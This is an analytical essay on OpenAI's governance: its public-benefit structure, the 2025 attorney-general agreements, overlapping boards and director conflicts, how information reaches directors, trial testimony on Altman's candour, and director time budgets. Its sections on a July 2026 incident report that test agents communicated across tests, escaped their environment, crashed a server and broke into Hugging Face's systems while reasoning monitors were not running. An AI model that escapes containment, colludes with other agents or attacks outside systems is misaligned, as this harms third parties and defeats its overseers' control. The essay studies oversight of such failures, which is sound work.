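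*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis, 2025) is harsher about the PBC as a whole. Christopher Marquis, who teaches management at Cambridge, argues that shareholders' right to sue is hollow because the harms of AI mostly fall on people who are not shareholders. He also complains that a goal like benefiting all of humanity can justify almost anything, and that Delaware requires a progress report only every two years, which the company can keep from the public. He still calls the PBC a promising tool, and wants states to require specific goals and independent audits.

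### The nonprofit

A nonprofit's directors have to serve its mission, and it has no shareholders whose interests might compete with that mission. Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity's directors just because the charity is supposed to benefit them, so state attorneys general enforce this duty. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The department identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because OpenAI does business and holds charitable assets there.

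For this purpose, an attorney general is a better enforcer than a shareholder because they do not profit from the company's success and can step in before anyone gets hurt. Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta did so during the restructuring. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after they pressed it. But enforcement depends on two elected officials with many other duties. If a future attorney general loses interest in OpenAI or does not want to upset a large local employer, a worried citizen has no easy way to make them act.

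### The 2025 agreements

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in return for a list of commitments. An ordinary PBC can trade safety off against returns, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars OpenAI Group from doing so. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which makes it harder for OpenAI to drop than a policy on its website. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, singled out the rule as the most important improvement.

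The agreement has some force. OpenAI accepted that a San Francisco court would settle any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission, and California can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense.

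How much the mission-only rule achieves depends partly on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, because directors can consider investors' returns when they classify a decision as commercial. Setting a launch date is both a safety decision and a commercial one, as is spending computing power on a new product instead of on testing. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

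The rule also cannot make a director cautious. A director who thinks only about the mission might still want to release a model quickly, believing that it will help cure diseases or that a more reckless competitor will otherwise get there first. A court would find it very hard to tell that director from one who was thinking about the share price. The wording of the mission may matter too. Jennings's office described it as including the "safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published a year after the agreements, says that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the process. The California agreement keeps the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's own certificate of incorporation, so it is unclear whether the change has any legal effect.

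The Foundation's control is not permanent either. It depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which the Foundation's board can choose to give up. California gets advance notice of changes that would weaken these shares' rights, but the agreement does not give it an explicit veto.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule in September 2026. Its main example was an incident that July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident seems like weak evidence of a breach. It shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but directors who never thought about money could have overseen the same failure. Showing that the company broke the rule would require knowing what the directors discussed and why they decided as they did. The *OpenAI Report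 Card* notes that Bonta's office has opened an investigation into the incident, which may be the best chance of finding out.

### Who sits on the two boards

The agreements rely on the Foundation's board to supervise the company's board, but the two boards share most of their directors. By the time of the *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. California had given OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that requirement by appointing Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Kolter and Christiano cannot outvote the other nine, though they have more influence on the safety committee.

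The overlap has a reasonable defence. A separate Foundation board would know less about the business and depend even more on what managers told it. On safety, the two roles should not conflict, since a director has to put the mission first on either board.

Problems arise with other decisions, such as raising money, preparing for a stock market listing, or deciding whether something is a safety issue at all. If nine directors call a decision commercial at one board's meeting, the same nine are unlikely to overrule it at the other's. California responded by requiring these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. The training may help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but directors who understand their duties can still have divided loyalties.

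Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This was too strong, since the nonprofit's board had briefly removed the chief executive two years earlier. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support when he testified in 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role, but it is still an odd thing for its chair to say.

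Some directors also have other business with OpenAI:

- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. OpenAI features both companies on its website.
- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, a company that OpenAI lists as a partner.
- D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.
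- Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest is about $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has been in talks to sell it power.

Some of these conflicts are more serious than others. Customers want good models at a low price, but an unsafe model could hurt them too, so Vélez and Vince may have fairly balanced incentives. A stake in a supplier is more worrying. If the board halted a large training run, OpenAI might need fewer chips and less electricity, and a director who owned part of a supplier could lose money. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering that loss, but it does not require them to sell their shares.

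California also required most of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, "in the determination of the PBC Board". This requirement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the board decides whether its own members are independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company can easily meet a narrow version of the test.

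Delaware courts examine directors' independence more closely when a shareholder sues, as they did with Blue Bell. One of its directors, W.J. Rankin, had voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether the same person should be both chair and chief executive. The lower court took this as a sign of independence. Strine disagreed, because Rankin owed his career to Kruse's family, which had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Strine reasoned that voting against someone on a governance question is much easier than deciding to sue them. Similarly, an OpenAI director might be independent enough to question a budget but not to halt the company's most valuable model.

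On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman as part of an investigation into whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they own. The letter cites press reports that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, where he had put $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

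The letter bears on whether OpenAI's board can deal with a conflict of interest involving its chief executive, though it makes no finding against Altman and is not about safety. After the November 2023 crisis, the new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, but OpenAI disclosed no details. The House committee asked for a briefing on the audit committee's work and for OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies.

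### Anthropic's trust and the scholars' doubts

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem by changing who picks the directors. Its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company. The trust would hold a special class of shares that let it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. This avoids the most awkward feature of OpenAI's arrangement, in which the people who appoint the directors are mostly the directors themselves. But the trustees' main power is to choose directors. The trust was not designed to halt a particular model, as OpenAI's safety committee can, and the directors it elects have the usual duty of PBC directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns.

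Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Being able to fix an experiment that goes wrong is sensible, but the same provision would let investors weaken the body meant to restrain them. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board makes the equivalent decision, which is whether to give up the special shares. Investors have no vote on it, but nine of the eleven directors who do also sit on the company's board.

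Legal scholars who have studied these arrangements tend to be sceptical. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), shortly after the November crisis, that an unusual corporate structure does not remove the pull of profit. Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who specialise in nonprofit law, examined OpenAI's original structure in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024) and highlighted the gap between a nonprofit's legal control of a business and its ability to use that control.

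"Amoral drift" is an economists' term for the tendency of companies with a social purpose to slide towards maximising profit. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures can prevent it. One is that these companies depend on investors and staff whose power does not come from the charter.

These arguments are mostly about incentives, and there are very few cases to test them on. A clear legal duty may matter more than they suggest. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to defend an unpopular decision with little outside support. Today, directors who wanted to halt a dangerous model could cite a rule that forbids them from considering investors' returns, and could ask two attorneys general to support them. That would help directors who already believed the model was dangerous.

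## Second check: what information reaches the board

Directors can only believe that a model is dangerous if the evidence reaches them, and it usually passes through managers first. Managers decide which test results go into a briefing, how to word them and which incidents are too small to mention. Most of these choices are innocent, and without them directors would get more detail than they could absorb. But this filtering gives managers, whom the board is supposed to check, a lot of influence over what the board sees.

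One way to test what information reaches a board is to ask whether bad news could get to the directors if the chief executive preferred that it didn't, how long they took to hear about past problems, and who told them. OpenAI is an unusually good company to study because several of its former directors and executives have answered such questions under oath.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

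*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) explains why a chief executive may withhold information from the board. In its model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. Sharing information gets the chief executive better advice, which helps their projects succeed, but it also makes directors better able to step in and overrule them. A stricter board is more likely to overrule them, so the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it.

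An example with invented numbers shows how this can backfire. Suppose a chief executive gains 3 points from good advice on a project and loses 10 points if they lose control of it. If an informed board would overrule them one time in five, they lose 2 points on average by sharing information, which is less than the 3 they gain from advice, so they share it. If the board would overrule them two times in five, the average loss rises to 4 points, so they stay silent. The stricter board therefore gets less information.

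Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is friendly to management. This challenges the view that November 2023 showed OpenAI needs tougher directors. The conclusion may apply especially well to frontier AI, because a chief executive who expects little useful technical advice from part-time directors loses little by withholding information from them.

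The result depends on the chief executive being free to choose what to share. If managers have to report certain facts, or directors can get them from someone else, a board can be strict without losing information. Adams and Ferreira also consider solving the problem by giving the two jobs to separate boards. OpenAI has two boards, but most of the Foundation's directors sit on both, so an executive who confides in one has more or less confided in the other.

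It is hard to say how well the theory describes OpenAI in 2023. Toner has testified that Altman resisted the board's oversight, which is how the theory predicts a chief executive will respond to a strict board. But the directors may also have become strict because they felt uninformed, and one company's history is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### When outside directors help

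There is better evidence on the related question of whether outside directors help when they know little about the company. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that adding outside directors improves a company's performance when information about the company is easy to get, and worsens performance when that information is hard to get.

This is normally hard to study. If companies with many outside directors do badly, the directors may have caused the trouble, or the trouble may have led the company to bring them in. Duchin and colleagues got around this problem by using the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. The stock exchanges soon required independent majorities on the whole board as well. In 2000, 36% of the companies did not yet meet the audit committee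 rule, so they had to add outsiders. The researchers could then compare what happened by 2005 to these companies and to those that had already complied.

They judged the cost of information by looking at stock analysts. If few analysts follow a company, and their profit forecasts are inaccurate and disagree with each other, outsiders probably find that company hard to understand. An early draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), gives these estimates for a rise of ten percentage points in outsiders' share of the board, which is roughly what the law forced on companies that had to change:

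| Cost of information | Change in return on assets | Change in market value relative to assets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up 2.9 percentage points | Up 19% |
| High | Down 3.9 percentage points | Down 31% |

Across all companies, the study found that independent directors had no clear effect on performance, because gains at some companies roughly cancelled out losses at others. That might explain why earlier researchers had so much trouble finding a link.

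The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. The average company in the sample had a return on assets of about 15%, so a loss of almost four points from changing one or two directors seems large. When Duchin and colleagues left out the change in the law and compared companies whose boards had changed by different amounts, the gain in return on assets at the easily understood companies was about a sixth as large.

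A frontier AI company is probably among the harder ones for outside directors to learn about. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. A director who knows too little to improve profits might still improve safety by asking for a delay, but an uninformed director can also delay the wrong model and approve the dangerous one. Adding independent directors to OpenAI's board may therefore achieve little unless someone also makes it easier for them to get information.

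### What "cleared" tells a board

An illustrative example shows how much depends on candour. Suppose that one in ten of a company's planned releases has a serious hidden problem. Managers report "cleared" to the board for every sound release, and also for a share *f* of the bad ones. They report the remaining bad ones honestly. When the directors hear "cleared", the chance that the release is bad is:

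0.1*f* ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*f*)

The first part counts the bad releases that managers report as cleared, and the part in brackets counts all releases they report as cleared. The last column below adds a second channel through which bad news reaches the board without passing through the same managers. This channel catches half of the hidden cases.

| Share of bad releases reported as "cleared" (*f*) | Risk after "cleared" | Risk with a second channel |
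|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 5.3% |

If *f* is 1, managers clear everything, and the directors are left with the 10% risk they started with. Even a long and impressive briefing gives them no information about whether this model is safe.

*f* can be high even if nobody lies. The directors would face the same 5.3% whether managers hid half of the bad results or ran tests that missed half of the problems. This is one reason arguments about Altman's character, though relevant, cannot settle whether OpenAI's board is well informed.

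A good track record does not prove that managers' briefings are reliable either. If managers clear half of the bad releases, the board still has about a one-in-three chance of approving 20 cleared releases without a bad one. If they clear every bad release, the chance is still about 12%. Directors therefore have to examine the reporting itself. They could track how often managers volunteer bad news, which honest managers in this example would do for one release in ten. They could also compare the briefings for a few past releases with the raw test results. Kolter has testified that the SSC often asked for more information before finishing a review, which at least suggests that it does not always accept the first briefing as complete.

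The second channel also has to be separate from the first. An engineer who knows only what managers have passed on, or who is afraid of them, will catch far fewer than half of the hidden cases.

### The testimony on candour

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and the owner of its competitor xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's purpose to enrich themselves. The trial in Musk v. Altman lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026, and Musk's lawyers spent much of it on Altman's honesty. Several people who had described the 2023 crisis only in interviews, or not at all, had to describe it under oath.

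Toner repeated that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said this did not surprise her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board do its job.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. OpenAI's defenders had argued that almost nobody at the company expected the launch to matter, but Zilis made the new claim that the directors as a group had objected to not hearing about it, a year before some of them dismissed Altman. However, Zilis is far from neutral. She works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times noted in *In OpenAI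 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The testimony about safety approvals matters more, because Toner had said in 2024 that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes but had not said which ones. Two cases came up at the trial. In one, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing, its search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. That internal group, separate from the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, described the episode in court. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to get used to following its own rules before the models became more powerful. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the episode was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's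 dismissal.

The other case came from Murati, who testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*). The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever's written complaint to the directors covered the same dispute.

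On this account, Altman misled his chief technology officer, not the directors. This is still a problem for the board, and perhaps a worse one, because if Murati had believed him, she could have told the directors in good faith that the model needed no review. Directors who checked whether she was honest would have found that she was, but they would still have been wrong about whether the model needed review.

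McCauley said all this left the directors with "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", even though the board oversaw the company mainly by relying on what managers told it, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Toner also said there was no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

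### What Sutskever's memo rested on

The most useful evidence on how information reached the directors is Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces in part. In 2023, at the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against each other. He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

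As chief scientist, Sutskever saw Altman at work far more than Toner or McCauley did. Yet he had been considering his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If a board member took that long and then resorted to disappearing email, an ordinary engineer would have found it much harder to speak up.

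But the memo also shows how unreliable a secret channel can be. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He accused Altman of lying to her about the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive he believed was general counsel at the time, and passed on a claim that another company had in effect fired Brockman. He never asked Kwon or Brockman about these claims. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, Sutskever did not know. He had thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but later realised he had only heard about it from someone else.

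Sutskever said he learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", though he did not say that the accusations were false. The directors investigated little before they acted, and he thought they rushed the process because they were inexperienced. Investigating was difficult, since asking Kwon might have alerted Altman. Still, the 52-page memo was full of screenshots from one executive, which made it closer to one witness's account than to the large body of evidence its length might suggest.

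### The answers from Altman and the current board

Altman denied trying to deceive anyone. He testified that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings with the board, and that there had been a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion", as KTVU reported in *Live updates*. He also doubted that candour was the full reason for his dismissal, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning (Daily Journal, 2026, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*). Their request is fair evidence of how sure they were of their decision, but weaker evidence of whether he had kept them informed, because people can want a chief executive back for reasons unrelated to trust.

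Taylor also testified, but DW reported his evidence on a takeover offer led by xAI, not on Altman's candour. His clearest statement on Altman's candour is still from 2024, when he and Summers called Altman "highly forthcoming". Kolter, who joined the board in August 2024, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

All of the witnesses had a personal stake. Toner and McCauley were defending the biggest decision of their time on the board, Murati has since co-founded an AI company, and Altman had stood to lose his job. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her something false about a safety review. Her testimony is probably the hardest to dismiss, because she did not take the old board's side. She wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, pressed the directors to justify removing him, and testified that they had not followed a process anyone could trust.

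The evidence that the 2023 board was badly informed is strong. Even Altman did not claim to have told the directors about ChatGPT in advance, at least in the reported testimony. The evidence that he deliberately misled them about safety is weaker, because it depends on a few people's memories of conversations and because Altman denies intending to. The first finding matters more for judging the board, because directors who do not know what is going on cannot oversee it, whatever the reason.

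David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument for Musk's side. He testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a required safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed the facts they hoped to prove rather than offering evidence that Altman had skipped a review. His argument is still right, because a board that hears about skipped reviews only when something goes wrong will hear about them too late.

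### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him two to three years to bring his claims, which were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

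The verdict was a complete win for OpenAI, but the jury did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors, whether GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its review, or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Even if Musk had sued on time, the jury might not have decided the first two questions, because his claims were about what OpenAI owed to its charitable purpose and to him as a donor. Altman's candour came up mainly because his lawyers and Musk's disputed whom the jury should believe.

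So the trial did not settle whether Altman deceived the board. It produced sworn testimony that lawyers on both sides could challenge, which is better evidence than podcast interviews and anonymous quotes but is not a finding by a court.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

The testimony concerns a board that no longer exists. A more recent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain pieced together how the warning signs moved through the company, largely from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed afterwards. In the sequence below, "agents" are AI models working on tasks by themselves.

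| When | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents working on separate tests were communicating with each other | Staff did not understand what it meant |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a particular test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
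| Later in July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend | OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

The agents' communication began on 12 May, about ten weeks before OpenAI's public disclosure. Staff had at least three occasions to decide whether what they were seeing was serious, and each time they carried on.

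The signs look alarming in the table partly because it leaves out everything else happening at the company in those weeks. A company that runs a huge number of tests will also see plenty of strange behaviour that leads nowhere. One OpenAI employee said that related incidents "have been happening for a while". This helps explain why nobody raised the alarm, because people stop noticing what happens all the time. But a board should know about a run of similar incidents, since a director who hears of five in a row may see a pattern that the staff dealing with each one have missed.

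This account gives no sign that managers hid anything from the directors. Instead, *f* seems to have been high because the people closest to the problem did not recognise it. If so, replacing Altman with a perfectly candid chief executive would have made little difference in May, because he could not have reported a problem that nobody had understood.

OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier containment failures, or whether anyone consulted it before tests resumed on 7 July. That is the most important fact for this check because it would show where oversight failed. If the committee first heard about the problem after Hugging Face went public, it was in much the same position as the directors who read about ChatGPT on Twitter. If it knew in June and let the tests continue, the information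 reached it, and the fault lies in how it judged that information or what it felt able to do. In September the coalition asked OpenAI to explain, in its first annual report on the mission, how it had kept the committee informed.

### Other ways for news to reach the board

Boards in other industries have long had ways to learn what the chief executive has not chosen to tell them. One is internal audit, a team that works inside the company but reports to the board instead of to senior managers. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should adopt it. He starts from the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is the specialists who help and challenge them, which at OpenAI would include the safety teams and the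 Safety Advisory Group. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and tells the directors what it finds.

OpenAI's safety teams answer to the company's managers. Without internal auditors as a third line, directors learn how well the safety teams are working from the same managers those teams are supposed to challenge. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, which could supervise internal auditors. But for safety, it would make more sense for the auditors to report to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members owe their duty only to the mission.

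An auditor only needs to check whether the company did what it said it would do, which is often much easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, an auditor could have looked for a record of the safety review or for written advice from the lawyers that no review was necessary. That would have settled within days something that Sutskever still did not know two years later, without anyone having to judge Altman's character. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning did not run on the tests involved in the July incident. An auditor could have found that gap beforehand by comparing a list of tests with a list of monitored tests.

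Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the results depend on how good the auditors are at spotting weak practices. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but these are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Audit also works best when there is a rule to check against, and in May 2026 OpenAI may not have had one for what staff should do when test agents start communicating with each other.

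Directors who talk directly to staff can learn of worries that no rule covers. The 2023 board learned most of what it knew this way, but it depended on a few senior people deciding to take a risk in secret. Routine meetings would work better. If directors met safety staff every month without managers present, a meeting would not look like an accusation, and nobody could tell which employee had raised what. Directors could also hear from several people separately, which might have exposed how much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati.

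In such meetings, directors will hear from people who have grudges or know only part of the story, so they will need to check what they hear. Under Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who feels watched might also confide in the board less. That risk seems worth taking if the board was already relying too much on the chief executive, but a board that got its information only from unhappy employees would be no better off.

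Written dissent is the easiest of these remedies to adopt. When the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, any member who disagrees could write a page explaining why, and the company would have to pass it to the SSC unedited. The directors would then know the experts were divided, which managers can easily leave out of a summary. The page would also put some legal pressure on directors, because they can breach their Caremark duty by consciously ignoring a known danger, and a written warning makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know. Written dissent only helps, though, when there is a formal decision to disagree with and someone already thinks it is wrong.

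None of these would reliably have brought the first signs in May to the board. A list of events that staff must report to the SSC, whether or not they seem important, would have the best chance of doing so. Blue Bell's directors might have acted earlier if every positive listeria test had gone to them automatically. An AI company could likewise require a report whenever a model gets around the limits on a test. The committee would receive many reports of unimportant events and would need someone with the time and skill to read them.

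### The dismissed employees' letter

Employees are part of any second channel, so what happens to those who use it matters. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety and alignment employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter to the SSC. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warns that colleagues have become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at the company. They also sent the letter to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council.

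All three had been close to the work the committee oversees. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and on whether people can still follow AI models' reasoning. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

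OpenAI's side of the story appears in the letter only through the accusations that the three set out to answer:

- **Leaking.** They deny having given The Information, a technology news site, the material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say that the article damaged their own work.
- **Sharing too much with outsiders.** Korbak and Balesni say they believed that their contacts with outside groups were part of their jobs. Policies for the investigation were still being written, according to the letter, and Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
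- **Reading an executive's email.** Wang says that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- **A memo at board level.** They had heard rumours of an allegation that they shared one. They say that nobody at OpenAI ever put it to them.

These answers are plausible but one-sided, and OpenAI may have evidence that the letter does not mention. A company is entitled to dismiss people for leaking secrets or reading an executive's private messages, even if they work on safety. Korbak and colleagues also do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for telling the board about a dangerous model.

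The effect on remaining staff may be bad even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who sees three safety colleagues lose their jobs, and does not know which rule they broke, will probably be more careful about whom they talk to. In the illustrative example, a second channel that caught half of the hidden cases cut the risk from 5.3% to 2.7%. If fear reduced the share it caught to a quarter, the risk would rise to 4%, even with the channel still open and managers as candid as before.

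The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access inside the company, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help OpenAI too, because it could enforce them without frightening people who had done nothing wrong.

Balesni says he discussed his work on monitoring with members of the board. This is encouraging, because it means at least some safety staff could talk to directors in 2026 without going through Altman. The SSC could easily use that kind of access to look into the dismissals. It could interview the three former employees itself, ask the company for its evidence, and find out whether it is true that nobody raised the board-level memo with them before they lost their jobs.

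## Third check: whether directors have the time, expertise and staff

Interviewing three former employees and checking their story against the company's would take the SSC many hours, and some of the questions would be technical. Directors who receive good information still need time to read it and enough knowledge to notice what is wrong with it. They also need staff to investigate further, who should work for the board and not for the managers whose decisions it is reviewing. Good staff can save directors time, and an expert director needs fewer explanations, but a board that is badly short of time, expertise or staff will struggle.

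### How many hours a director has

Most directors spend far more time on the role than Nissan's did under the carmaker's former chief, Carlos Ghosn. Nissan's board meetings averaged 19 minutes, as Davis noted in *Closing the Information Gap* (2019). The *Director Pulse Survey* by Spencer Stuart, which recruits executives and directors, found an average of 321 hours a year for public companies and 150 for private ones. *Time Commitment*, by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, gives a usual range of 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day.

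A simple formula turns these figures into a time budget:

hours per release = annual hours × share spent on safety ÷ number of major releases

A director who works 250 hours a year, spends 40% of them on safety and has 12 major releases to consider can give each one about 8.3 hours. The number of releases depends on what counts as major, because AI companies also ship smaller and specialised versions of their models. The table therefore uses three release counts, with the share of time spent on safety fixed at a guess of 40%.

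| Director's hours per year | 6 releases | 12 releases | 24 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (private-company average) | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 250 | 16.7 hours | 8.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 321 (public-company average) | 21.4 hours | 10.7 hours | 5.4 hours |

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and safeguards. A director who needs three minutes for each dense page would take five hours to read a 100-page card. With 12 releases a year, a director working the average hours for a private-company director would have no time left to question anyone about the card, while one working the public-company average would have a little under six hours left for briefings, discussion and the decision.

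Some members can give more time than this. Kolter has no vote on the company's board, so he can presumably spend most of his OpenAI time on safety. If he worked 50 days a year, which is in the range Egon Zehnder gives for the chair of a whole board, he would have about 33 hours for each of 12 releases.

But the budget covers only releases, and the committee should also be following training runs, internal use and security. A single incident could use up a director's hours for the whole year. Not For Private Gain notes that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 194 hours, more than the average private-company director spends on board work in a year. It would be unreasonable to ask a director to do this, but the committee might well want someone other than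 the company's managers to choose which messages it sees.

### Board 3.0

Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, law professors at Columbia, think the modern board's design leaves it short of capacity. Their paper *Board 3.0* (2019) describes two earlier models. Board 1.0, the usual kind in the 1950s and 1960s, consisted of the chief executive's colleagues and confidants and the company's own lawyers and bankers. They gave advice and rarely got in the way. This model lost favour in the 1970s, partly because the directors of Penn Central, a large railroad, had not known about its problems before it went bankrupt. Board 2.0, which replaced it, consists of part-time independent directors whose main job is to monitor managers.

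Gilson and Gordon argue that companies have since outgrown Board 2.0. Between 1976 and 2017, annual revenue at the bank that is now JPMorgan Chase grew from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion, and its workforce grew from fewer than 10,000 to more than 250,000. Over roughly the same period, its board shrank from 24 directors to about 12 because experts believed that small boards monitor best. The bank lost $6.2 billion on trades meant to reduce its risk. A bigger board would function less well, and extra committees would leave each director knowing about only one part of the business.

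They call directors "thinly informed" because boards meet about every two months and managers largely decide what directors see. Directors are also "under-resourced" because they have no staff who could investigate the business for them. And they are "boundedly motivated" because doing the job brilliantly earns them little extra money, while a public failure could embarrass them at the end of a distinguished career.

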